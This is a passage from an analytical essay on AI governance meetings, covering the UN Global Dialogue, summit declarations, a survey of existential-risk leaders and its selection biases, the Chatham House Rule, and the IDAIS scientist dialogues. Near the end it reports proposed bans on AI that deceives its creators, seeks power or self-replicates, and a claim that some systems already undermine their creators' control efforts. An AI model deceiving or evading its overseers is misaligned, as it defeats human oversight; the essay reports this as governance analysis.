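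Hickok and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the summit series is run. It has no permanent secretariat and no transparent way of choosing hosts, so organisations can't plan or raise money far ahead and often get involved at the last minute. This does the most harm to groups with long journeys and small budgets.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people these barriers keep away, and the evidence on language is especially thin. The regional and online consultations that the coalitions requested would help with both language and cost.

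### The UN's Global Dialogue, July 2026

All 193 member states could attend the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026, so the host did not choose which countries came. The ITU promised that developing countries would take part with full standing, "not as observers". Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all 193 sat at the same table. But the official summary counts delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In an earlier event report from the Global Network Initiative, one of the co-chairs put the number at over 100. By the official count, about 30 countries could have taken part on equal terms but sent no delegation.

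Universal membership broadened input on the agenda more than it broadened attendance. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, two small countries outside the usual leading group. They held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that participants could also propose how to structure the meeting. The co-chairs invited governments and other organisations to apply to lead discussions on the meeting's four themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

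The consultations also revealed a disagreement that might not have come up in a smaller meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with things such as computing power, data and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first. This result doesn't fit very well with the criticism, sometimes made, that safety is a preoccupation of rich countries and AI companies, because civil society made more submissions than any other group.

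The drawback was that the meeting could decide very little. Aneja and Gupta point out that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They also found AI in warfare and domestic surveillance largely missing from the Dialogue, perhaps because governments that use AI for these purposes had equal seats too. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for financing and measurable progress. The civil society coalitions complained that they had few chances to engage directly with governments, a complaint also made about New Delhi.

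Powerful participants also had other forums. The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva, and three weeks earlier the leaders of the G7 had discussed AI regulation at a working lunch in Évian with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. France included India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt in that summit's discussions, so a few governments from the Global South had access to both meetings.

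China offers countries in the Global South another route. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, is based on equality between countries but treats only governments as proper participants. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that around 40 states, mainly from the Global South, joined China's workshops, and that there was no complete official list of those states. A meeting can therefore give priority to southern governments and still exclude people outside government.

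Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which more than one participant called the UN Dialogue the first genuine opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the Dialogue abstract. The discussion was held under the Chatham House Rule, so readers can't tell whether anyone from those governments agreed. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

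The next summit in the Bletchley series will also be in Geneva, in 2027, but it is a separate event hosted by Switzerland. As of March 2026, the United Arab Emirates had announced that it would co-host, but this had not been confirmed. Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer people from the Global Majority will come once the series returns to Europe. They want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together there rather than on separate tracks. Tennison thinks Swiss neutrality and experience of direct democracy could help, but only if planning doesn't start at the last minute again.

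### Whether the larger summit promised less

Defenders of small meetings argue that large open summits become trade shows and weaken safety commitments. Some of their best evidence comes from critics of closed meetings. Hickok and colleagues compare the summits to "trade shows", and Tennison, who calls Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", thinks it came closest to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies.

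The two declarations largely support her claim. The table compares the New Delhi declaration with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original or current signatories | 28 countries and the EU at the summit | 89 countries and two organisations |
| Dangers | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", including misuse and loss of control; also bias and disinformation | "Potential security aspects" |
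| Human rights | Named as needing protection | No mention |
| Governments' undertakings | Identify shared risks, build national policies to deal with them, support safety research, meet again in 2024 | Foster "shared understanding" and cooperate on voluntary projects |
| Companies | Strong responsibility for safety, including testing; encouragement to be open about plans to limit dangerous capabilities | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
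| Poorer countries | General support for capacity-building | A charter on access and several platforms for sharing tools, uses and research |

Neither declaration creates legal duties, and the Bletchley text has many escape clauses such as "as appropriate". But the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi text. Its signatories include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and a text that all of them can accept will probably not require much of them. The New Delhi declaration is more specific than Bletchley's on access to AI, but even there it contains no promise of money.

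Admitting more of the Global South did not necessarily weaken the commitments. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia all agreed at Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risk, and the countries that refused to sign at Paris were the United States and Britain. India also chose a different subject for its summit, which someone worried about catastrophe may see as dilution but a government that can't afford enough computing power may see as progress. Closing the doors on 19 February did not stop the summit from being a trade show, since technology executives were prominent that day.

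The most concrete agreement at Bletchley, on safety testing, involved fewer governments than the declaration. This supports the view that small groups can agree on more, but it also supports the critics' objection, because the host had left the Global South out of that smaller group.

The number of countries an agreement needs depends on its purpose. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* raises the possibility of an informal group of the most advanced AI nations. Tanner and colleagues report the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Those two governments could therefore cover most training of frontier models, but not most misuse. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) compares AI with terrorism and cybersecurity, where bad actors can move or hide their location, and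 considers this need for global reach perhaps the strongest argument for including more countries. Governments that joined late may also be less willing to enforce rules they had no part in writing.

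## The objection from inside the field that chosen guests produce agreement

Some critics of closed meetings share the organisers' fear of existential risk, and a few have been guests themselves. They suspect that when an organiser invites like-minded people and then announces that they agree, the agreement mostly reflects who was invited. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by how the participants were chosen. Agreement among experts is much weaker evidence for their conclusions if the organiser chose people who were likely to agree.

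### The survey of "leaders" in February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event for leading figures in work on existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, runs it. The organisers surveyed the guests before the 2026 Summit and published the answers of the 59 who consented in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the report, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

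The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers also asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033.

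Respondents then rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more):

- AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it.
- "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-run future good as well as to avoid catastrophe, averaged +0.51.
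- Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning systems with goals that people did not intend, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

Respondents could also name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States most often. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. A donor who took these answers as the view of the field's leaders might well move money from research to advocacy.

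### How an organiser can produce a consensus

In the comments, a critic whom the organiser addresses as Jan described an echo chamber with four steps:

1. The organiser invites people partly because they share a cluster of ideas.
2. The organiser tells them to read memos in which some of the most central people in that cluster advocate something.
3. The organiser polls them.
4. The organiser reports the results as what "leaders and key thinkers" in the field agree on.

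Jan thought the organisers had selected heavily for an outlook associated with Constellation and Trajan House, shared workplaces in Berkeley and Oxford. Jan guessed that the invitees represented "maybe ~30%" of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Several widely read memos by high-status people had promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority, and the organisers had put those memos high on the reading list. Jan still thought the survey was useful in some sense, but that it mostly amplified existing voices.

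The organiser accepted that the guests had similar views, as one would expect at an event focused on existential risk. Another commenter objected that several schools of thought worry about existential risk and the organisers had drawn mainly on one.

The organiser responded more fully about the reading list, acknowledging that the agenda included talks on AI-enabled human takeover and that some people had read the agenda and the memos before taking the survey. But the organisers had recommended particular memos only at the beginning, and soon ranked them by guests' votes instead. Memos calling for more attention to the dangers of aligned AI (AI that does what its operators want, including operators who want power) got many votes, and some of the organisers' early picks got fewer. The organiser also thought that many guests had probably finished the survey before engaging with the memos,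 but admitted to not having the full data.

This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the organisers steered the guests, but the votes are weak evidence about selection, because guests who already shared an outlook would vote for memos that expressed it. The organisers could test the point about timing if they had recorded when each person answered the survey and first opened the memos. If support for work on AI-enabled takeover was just as high among the early respondents, that would mean the reading list had little effect.

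Jan also doubted that all the guests had interpreted the questions the same way. Some may have asked for more support for every issue, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and rated some issues lower to fund the rest. In a published comment that supports this guess, one respondent reported rating the issues mainly by how neglected they seemed, because he or she thought they all deserved much more support. A low score for misaligned AI from such a respondent would not mean that the problem was less important.

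The organisers warned that the respondents were self-selected and had probably already concluded that these risks deserved special attention. They also warned that publishing only the answers of people who consented added a second bias. They did not give the total number of guests, so readers can't tell how large that second bias might be.

The organisers were less careful about the word "agree". Their summary said that guests "broadly agree" that the field is short of talent rather than money. They based this on common themes in memos that guests had written for the event, not on the poll, and did not report how many guests wrote one. People who write memos may have stronger or more fashionable opinions than those who don't. One organiser defended the summary as accurate, "if roughly", and said the main lesson of the survey was that leaders hold a wide range of views. The spread of answers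 on extinction supports that, but someone who read only the list of agreed points would not have learned it.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that selection affects the forecasts too. Someone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to make a career in AI safety, and someone who worries about present harms is more likely to be called an AI ethicist and to stay away from a summit on existential security. Another commenter compared the results with a survey from late 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Half of those researchers gave median dates for full automation between about 2045 and some time after 2120, while half of the Summit's respondents gave dates for AGI between 2031 and 2036. Selection probably explains some of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the two surveys used different definitions and AI advanced quickly in the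 two years between them.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose the guests represent 30% of the field, as Jan guessed, and 73% of them favour some priority. (In the real survey, 43 of 59 is 73%.) Suppose also that only 40% of everyone else in the field favours it. Support in the whole field is then:

0.30 × 73% + 0.70 × 40% = 21.9% + 28.0% = 49.9%

Only about half the field would then support a priority that almost three-quarters of the guests supported. The 40% is invented, and the true figure could be higher or lower. If the guests are 30% of the field, the poll is consistent with overall support anywhere from 22%, if nobody else supports the priority, to 92%, if everybody else does.

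The 30% is a guess, and Jan applied it to the field's thinking, not to a count of people. The next table therefore varies both assumptions and keeps the guests' support at 73%.

| Support among everyone else | Guests are 10% of the field | Guests are 30% | Guests are 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 36% | 52% |
| 40% | 43% | 50% | 60% |
| 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

In the last row, the guests' views are typical, so selection does no harm, however few guests there are. A narrow guest list misleads only if the guests' views differ from those of the people left off, and a survey of the guests alone can't show whether they do, even if every guest answers.

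On these numbers, the invitations also seem to matter more than the reading list. If the memos had raised the guests' support from 63% to 73%, correcting for that would lower the estimate for the whole field by three points. If support among everyone else were 30% instead of 40%, the estimate would fall by seven points.

### Whether to invite each school's strongest dissenters

The commenter who thought the organiser had missed Jan's point named five schools that claim to care about existential risk:

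- people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI);
- Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems;
- academic machine learning researchers;
- people who study the risks that arise from many AI systems and from society;
- people close to Anthropic, who are more positive about racing to build AI.

One guest at the Summit thought that about two and a half of the five had been "decently" represented. The commenter proposed judging the Summit instead by whether the organisers had invited the few biggest critics of the consensus in each school. The candidates included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The commenter didn't know who had been invited, but expected the Summit to get a medium score, "not great, not terrible".

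This is a better measure than a headcount by school, since an organiser could invite the most agreeable member of each school and still hear no serious objection. Using it would improve the discussion much more than the poll, though. If all six dissenters the commenter suggested had come and opposed more work on AI-enabled takeover, support would have fallen from 73% (43 of 59) to 66% (43 of 65), a change that someone reading only the results would hardly have noticed.

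An organiser would also have to decide what counts as a school. *aog's Shortform*, a post about the field's intellectual "scenes", puts MIRI and Pause AI in one cluster, and Anthropic, Constellation and the research groups Redwood and METR in another. Under that grouping, a meeting could look balanced with two guests, one from each cluster, but the commenter would want at least five.

Some dissenters will also decline invitations. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with people in the field, chosen partly for their diverse opinions and backgrounds. The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. So a school of thought can be missing from a meeting even if the organiser didn't exclude it. The interviewees did, however, list "not enough independent thought" among the AI safety movement's mistakes, so Jan's worry is not a fringe one.

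aog also gives a reason for wanting like-minded guests. People who share a framework can develop ideas that seem strange to outsiders but make sense within it, and this seems to make new ideas more likely. A researcher with a half-formed proposal may get more from six colleagues who accept its premises than from a room where she has to defend the premises again. But this is a case for like-minded workshops, where the product is an idea that other people can test. It gives no support to polling the workshop afterwards to find out what the field thinks.

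### Why guest lists leak

Outsiders can't check whether an organiser invited dissenters unless they know who came, and the Chatham House Rule forbids participants from telling them. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher who had attended several events under the Rule, found it "more annoying than useful". His main complaint in *On the Chatham House Rule* is the secret guest list.

Many participants he asked did not know that the Rule covered the guest list, so the efforts of those who did know were mostly useless. He had broken this part of the Rule many times himself, and gives examples:

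- He forwarded an email about an event's logistics to his wife so that she would know where he was and what to pack for him. The organisers had sent it to everyone at once, so the guests' addresses were visible.
- At another event he got a printed schedule with a list of participants at the back. He left it in his luggage, where his wife found it and began to flip through it. She did not see any names, but she could have.
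- He told someone that he had seen a talk on a certain subject, without naming the speaker. The listener had seen the same talk and knew who it was.
- After another event, a man he had met there emailed him for advice on research projects. Garrabrant wanted to copy in a third person who had a suitable project, but the Rule got in the way. He ended up treating an ambiguous question as permission.

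None of these leaks did any obvious harm, but they show why attendance is harder to hide than remarks. A guest who is asked what was said at a meeting can answer that the Rule forbids telling, but if he is asked whether he knows someone he met there, that answer reveals that the person attended. Garrabrant thought that because people break this part of the Rule so often, they also take the rest less seriously, including the part that protects speakers.

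He proposed that everything said should stay under the Rule, but that attendance should be secret only for those who ask. He did not want people to opt in to the whole Rule, because he expected about half would, and nobody could keep track of that many. Secret attendance would be practical only if at most two people at an event wanted it, and he conceded that the plan would fail if he was wrong about the numbers. It could also harm people who did not want others to notice that they had asked.

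Having two versions of the Rule also burdens guests, who must remember which one applied to which event. Garrabrant thought this burden was small, since anyone who minded could treat every event as if the stricter version applied. He thought spending three minutes at the start on what everyone was agreeing to would do more good than having a single standard. He was less sure about some smaller changes he listed. Organisers could exempt formal talks unless a speaker objected, have everyone agree to the Rule at the start, give people a way to report their own mistakes, and let speakers waive their protection at the end.

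One reader replied that many organisers don't understand the full consequences of the Rule either. If so, some guest lists are probably secret because the organiser adopted a familiar rule, rather than because anyone there had something to hide. Garrabrant's proposal would make those lists public with almost no downside. It would work less well for a meeting with, say, officials from rival governments, where many guests might ask for secrecy.

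### The organisations that the EA Leaders Forum would not name

The Centre for Effective Altruism had already faced a dispute in 2019 about hidden attendance at its EA Leaders Forum. After it published the results of a survey of the guests, a reader asked whether nine organisations had been invited, including the charity evaluator GiveWell and the forum LessWrong. A member of the LessWrong team replied that no one representing LessWrong had been invited. Someone else reported that Rethink Charity and its projects, which had been invited in earlier years, had also been left out.

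The Centre declined to go through the rest of the list, because staff of some organisations might want to attend without the public knowing. A group that works mostly outside effective altruism might not want people to associate it with the movement. Answering for only some organisations would expose the ones that wanted privacy.

The reader thought this was a bad reason to give up so much transparency, since nearly all the organisations on the list worked squarely within effective altruism, and asked whether it was the true reason. The reader also argued that the Centre should either keep a meeting wholly secret or disclose it in full, and that the compromise had only "some trappings of transparency". The Centre insisted that it had given its true reason. Its representative had planned to answer yes or no for every organisation until one of them asked the Centre not to.

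A MIRI employee who had not attended defended the compromise. The employee argued that organisations can reasonably want different levels of association with the movement, and that it would be a shame if the Centre stopped publishing anything useful because it could not publish everything. This argument seems right, though limited. The survey results were worth having, and the Centre would probably have published nothing if the only alternative had been to publish everything.

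But the Centre had a third option, similar to Garrabrant's. It could have published the names of every organisation that agreed to be named and stated that the list might be incomplete. Outsiders could not then have told whether a missing organisation had stayed away or had attended but preferred not to be named. The risk of exposing an organisation came mainly from answering a reader's questions one at a time.

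The Centre admitted that the guests leaned towards longtermism and did not represent the whole movement, and it considered renaming the event. It recommended other data, such as its wider community survey, for a representative picture. Seven years later it still described its guests as leaders, and Jan was objecting to much the same thing.

Researchers as well as commenters asked for openness. In the post *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, Kemp's co-author called on the movement to make the leaders' forum and its funding decisions transparent, protect whistle-blowers and depend less on money from technology billionaires. The co-author thought the movement's members had good intentions but that its structure let them down. Someone had apparently warned the co-author that the paper would upset funders. A commenter from Open Philanthropy, one of the field's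 largest donors, replied that whoever gave this warning did not speak for it, and the head of EA Funds expressed interest in paying for critiques. Despite these welcome assurances, a junior researcher who depends on the same few donors might still decide it was safer to keep quiet.

### The wider charge of insularity

The choice of guests at a meeting would matter less if outsiders regularly checked what came out of it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the AI safety community largely sustains itself. They examined how its members form their ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes the work as a study of the field's "epistemic culture", meaning the habits and values by which a community decides what it knows. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups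 had merged into a single community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other.

They use an imaginary student to show how this works. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (a book about the dangers of AI), takes part in online forums and gets a job at a technology company, where she keeps reading the community's research in her spare time. At each stage the community supplies both her ideas and the colleagues who might have challenged them.

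Ahmed and colleagues describe the community in rich detail but don't measure how much people's views converge. They chose not to study parallel communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more inward-looking than AI ethics or academic physics. Closed meetings are also not among the four places they discuss. Anyone can read a web forum, which suggests that a field could develop a strong common outlook without private events. Insiders would also dispute that there is a single community, since they can list five schools that disagree about whether to stop building AI at all.

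Celia Ford's Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts more weight on money and friendship. A small circle of donors linked to effective altruism pays for much of the research and training. Researchers and donors often live and work in the same few buildings, and many researchers have colleagues who are also close friends or partners. Ford argues that people in such a bubble can mistake groupthink for truth, which lets a few ideas dominate the field's priorities.

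One of her examples is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Academics who study language technology complained that newcomers to this work kept reinventing existing methods. Newcomers who had regularly met those academics would have been less likely to reinvent their methods, though neither complaint proves that the work is a mistake.

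Ford also reports that in 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at mainstream conferences. One reason, which an organiser drawing up a guest list might also give, was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

In a small preprint, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as 27.8%, and Navaie was the only coder. The count probably understates how much checking happens later, because a paper can rarely cite a replication of a result it is announcing for the first time. Nine of the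 ten papers did discuss their own limitations or remaining risks.

Speed is the usual defence. Ford quotes Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team and found it much easier to take people he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considered far too slow for research on the newest systems. Someone who expects AGI within a few years may sensibly accept more groupthink in return for faster results, though a quick mistake that everybody shares could set research back by longer than peer review would have taken.

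Some readers of Transformer thought the criticism was out of date. One wrote that training programmes had once recruited mainly from effective altruism and related circles but now looked for people outside them, and that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, was paying for advertisements on LinkedIn. Another pointed to a £15 million grant programme through which Britain's AI Security Institute had tried to involve more academics. The first reader also asked whether academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. Ford gives no such comparison, and some of what she describes, including couples who work in the same field, is also common in universities.

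The main donor in Ford's account is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also the primary funder of Transformer, which published it. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the field's donors silence criticism, but it also means that an attack on the field's insularity depended on one of those donors.

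## The case for small, private meetings

A closed meeting can be the best way to do a particular job even if it is unrepresentative. However, a reason to keep one kind of meeting private may not apply to another. Schumer's defence of the Senate forums and Clifford's defence of Bletchley, for example, were about whom to invite, not about keeping the discussion private.

Guest, Aird and Heide make a fuller case for privacy itself in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), published the day before the Bletchley summit. Their advice is for organisers of unofficial talks, mostly between technical experts from American, Chinese and perhaps other institutions, on catastrophic risks from AI systems with unintended goals. They recommend that organisers keep secret who said what. But they also warn that confidentiality can reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways", and that it may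 do more harm than good at meetings between governments. Their argument therefore offers only limited support for government summits.

### Employees who speak for themselves

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI lab thinks her employer's safety tests miss something. If she says so on a public panel, journalists may report it as the company's position or as a revolt against it. In private, she can ask people at other companies whether they have a better test. Guest and colleagues expect the Chatham House Rule to make it "easier for participants to speak freely". They add that the rule can stop a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who first made it.

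AI Safety Connect, which runs invitation-only events for ministers, company executives and researchers, tried this format in New York on 13 October 2025. In the invitation to its *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025), it promised at most ten participants and the Chatham House Rule, and described guests' role as "providing input—not representing your organization". Guests had half an hour to discuss what makes safety coordination between companies work, and 45 minutes to discuss how to define and verify "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. The organisers called the workshop a pilot for a larger international series.

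One objection is that an employee who doesn't represent her company can't commit it to anything. The public has a strong interest in knowing if a company's own staff doubt its tests, but nobody can hold the company to an admission that attendees aren't allowed to attribute. The protection is also weakest in very small groups. If only one of ten guests works for a particular company, her colleagues could easily work out who had described its testing problems. The argument is therefore strongest for meetings where employees want advice from their peers, and much weaker where the company is asking outsiders to trust it.

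### Rivals with a shared problem

Companies that compete for customers may still have the same safety problems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) calls these problems "areas of mutual interest". The document came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, held in Singapore on 26 April 2025. It compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. Its examples for AI include some verification methods, risk management standards, and thresholds for deciding when a risk is too great. It argues that a company would lose little by sharing these, while an accident at one company could hurt all of them.

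This is a good argument for sharing, but companies could share by publishing. They need privacy mainly for things they aren't ready to publish, such as a near miss or a test that failed for reasons nobody yet understands. They may also need to know one another before they share such things. At a later closed workshop in Singapore, AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop*, the organisers wanted experts from eastern and western labs to develop "a shared vocabulary and relational trust" before work on the second Singapore Consensus. Someone who accepts the democratic objection would reply that people who agree on the vocabulary in private have already shaped the public document.

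Competition law also limits what rival companies can agree, even in private meetings. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the problem under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and an agreement between several companies to stop developing or releasing AI models is, in form, an agreement to limit output.

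Felstead applies this to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous ability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

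The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, since the companies have no agreement. The risk is greater if each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. It is greatest if the companies sign a formal agreement with one another. The features that would make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

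The companies might not be able to use safety as a defence, either. An American engineering society once argued that competition on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers may not want to spend years in court finding out and risk triple damages if they lose. Fear of that outcome can discourage lawful cooperation too. The White House accord of September 2026 may have reduced that fear, though Austin complained that the administration could still choose which coordination to punish.

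A workshop on how to test for dangerous abilities is much safer legally than one where companies agree what to do about the results. The New York invitation stayed closer to the first kind by limiting the discussion to "frameworks and protocols, not proprietary details". Felstead wants the law to allow more cooperation on safety, but even he opposes a general exemption for AI companies and prefers a narrow one, with conditions to stop it becoming "cover for ordinary collusion". Critics of closed meetings can raise the same concern, since one would expect collusion to happen when competitors meet in private.

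### Track II dialogue and the Pugwash precedent

A track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting between people from rival states. They may have close contacts in government, but they speak only for themselves. If a diplomat suggests a compromise, the other side may treat it as an offer. An academic can suggest the same compromise to see what is wrong with it, and her government can disown it if it goes badly.

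Guest and colleagues retell an example from Peter Jones, an experienced organiser of such talks. Two groups each believed that their own side's politics were complex and messy and the other side's were orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing out that they had the same belief about each other. They would probably have found it harder to discuss their own side's disorder in front of the press from home.

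The best-known precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain met from 1957 to discuss nuclear arms control. The organising committee thought it essential to keep secret who had said what. Pugwash also claimed that scientists, as scientists, could temporarily set aside their national loyalties. Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, historians whom Guest and colleagues quote, found that those loyalties "proved impossible to relinquish". They thought the belief was still useful because it perhaps helped maintain goodwill between the scientists when relations between their countries were bad.

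Guest and colleagues also report that Pugwash's credibility in the United States was damaged because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. President Johnson's administration avoided dealing with Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of talking to communist stooges. Others ignored Pugwash because they thought it was too anti-communist.

Pugwash's influence on arms control is harder to establish. Guest and colleagues write only that international networks of experts "seem to have been helpful" in promoting cooperation on nuclear weapons. To show more, a historian would have to trace a proposal from a Pugwash session to a government's negotiating position, and then show that the government would not have thought of it anyway. Goodwill between scientists may have mattered, but it is a much smaller achievement than a treaty.

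The precedent also shows why such talks are hard to design. Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expected the same of Chinese participants in talks about AI. Participants with close ties to their government can take ideas to people in power, but they may be less free to say things their government would dislike.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

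The most prominent attempt to do something similar for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and two computer scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI organised it with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide, who had co-written the advice to organisers, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the series. The Forum began inside FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

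The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which lists the signatories of each statement.

| Meeting | Signatories | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
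| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | International agreements and institutions for emergencies, stronger guarantees of safety, more research into safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | Mandatory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that an international body would help to verify, AI that is safe by design |

The statements became more specific over successive meetings. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that after the first meeting, Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems. In Beijing the participants named abilities that no system should have. The Venice statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not exceed such limits. This is some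 evidence that meeting repeatedly helps, since people who had to start again each time would probably have found it harder to get this far.

Participants also took positions that their governments had not. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had banned developing AI that seeks power, yet scientists from both countries publicly asked for such a ban. The signatories in Beijing included the founder of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. But no signatory of any of the four statements listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or an institution in Africa, India or Latin America.

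It is less clear that the participants needed privacy to reach these positions. IDAIS publishes the statements and a short summary of each meeting, but not who argued for what. Guest and colleagues mention that experts in China had already signed open letters from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Chinese and Western experts could evidently agree in public, then, on at least a short text about AI risk. A defender of private meetings can reply that a detailed list of prohibitions needs more discussion than an open letter, which seems right.

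Some evidence suggests that IDAIS affected policy, but most of it comes from people involved. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang claims that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies. IDAIS reports that the Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. Officials often express enthusiasm to distinguished visitors, so stronger evidence would be a regulation that used the statement's wording, or an official's account of what they changed after reading it.

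The independent evidence is weaker. The ITU cited the Ditchley and Beijing statements in its 2025 report, so people at a UN agency had read them. That year China also set up a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a victory for Chinese policy specialists who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but thinks the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. IDAIS may have helped those specialists at home by showing that eminent foreigners agreed with them, or it may have mattered very little.

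The timing also leaves the question open. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* notes that track II dialogues multiplied as the two governments signed joint UN resolutions, held a round of official talks on AI and agreed to limit its use in the control of nuclear weapons. Private talks could have encouraged the official ones, but better official relations could equally have made private talks easier to arrange. Any effect might also have come from dialogues other than IDAIS, since the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI counts 12 track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk.

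The signatories' own account suggests that the red lines had not restrained developers much. In March 2024 they asked for a ban on systems that deceive their creators. In Shanghai sixteen months later they said that some AI systems already "demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

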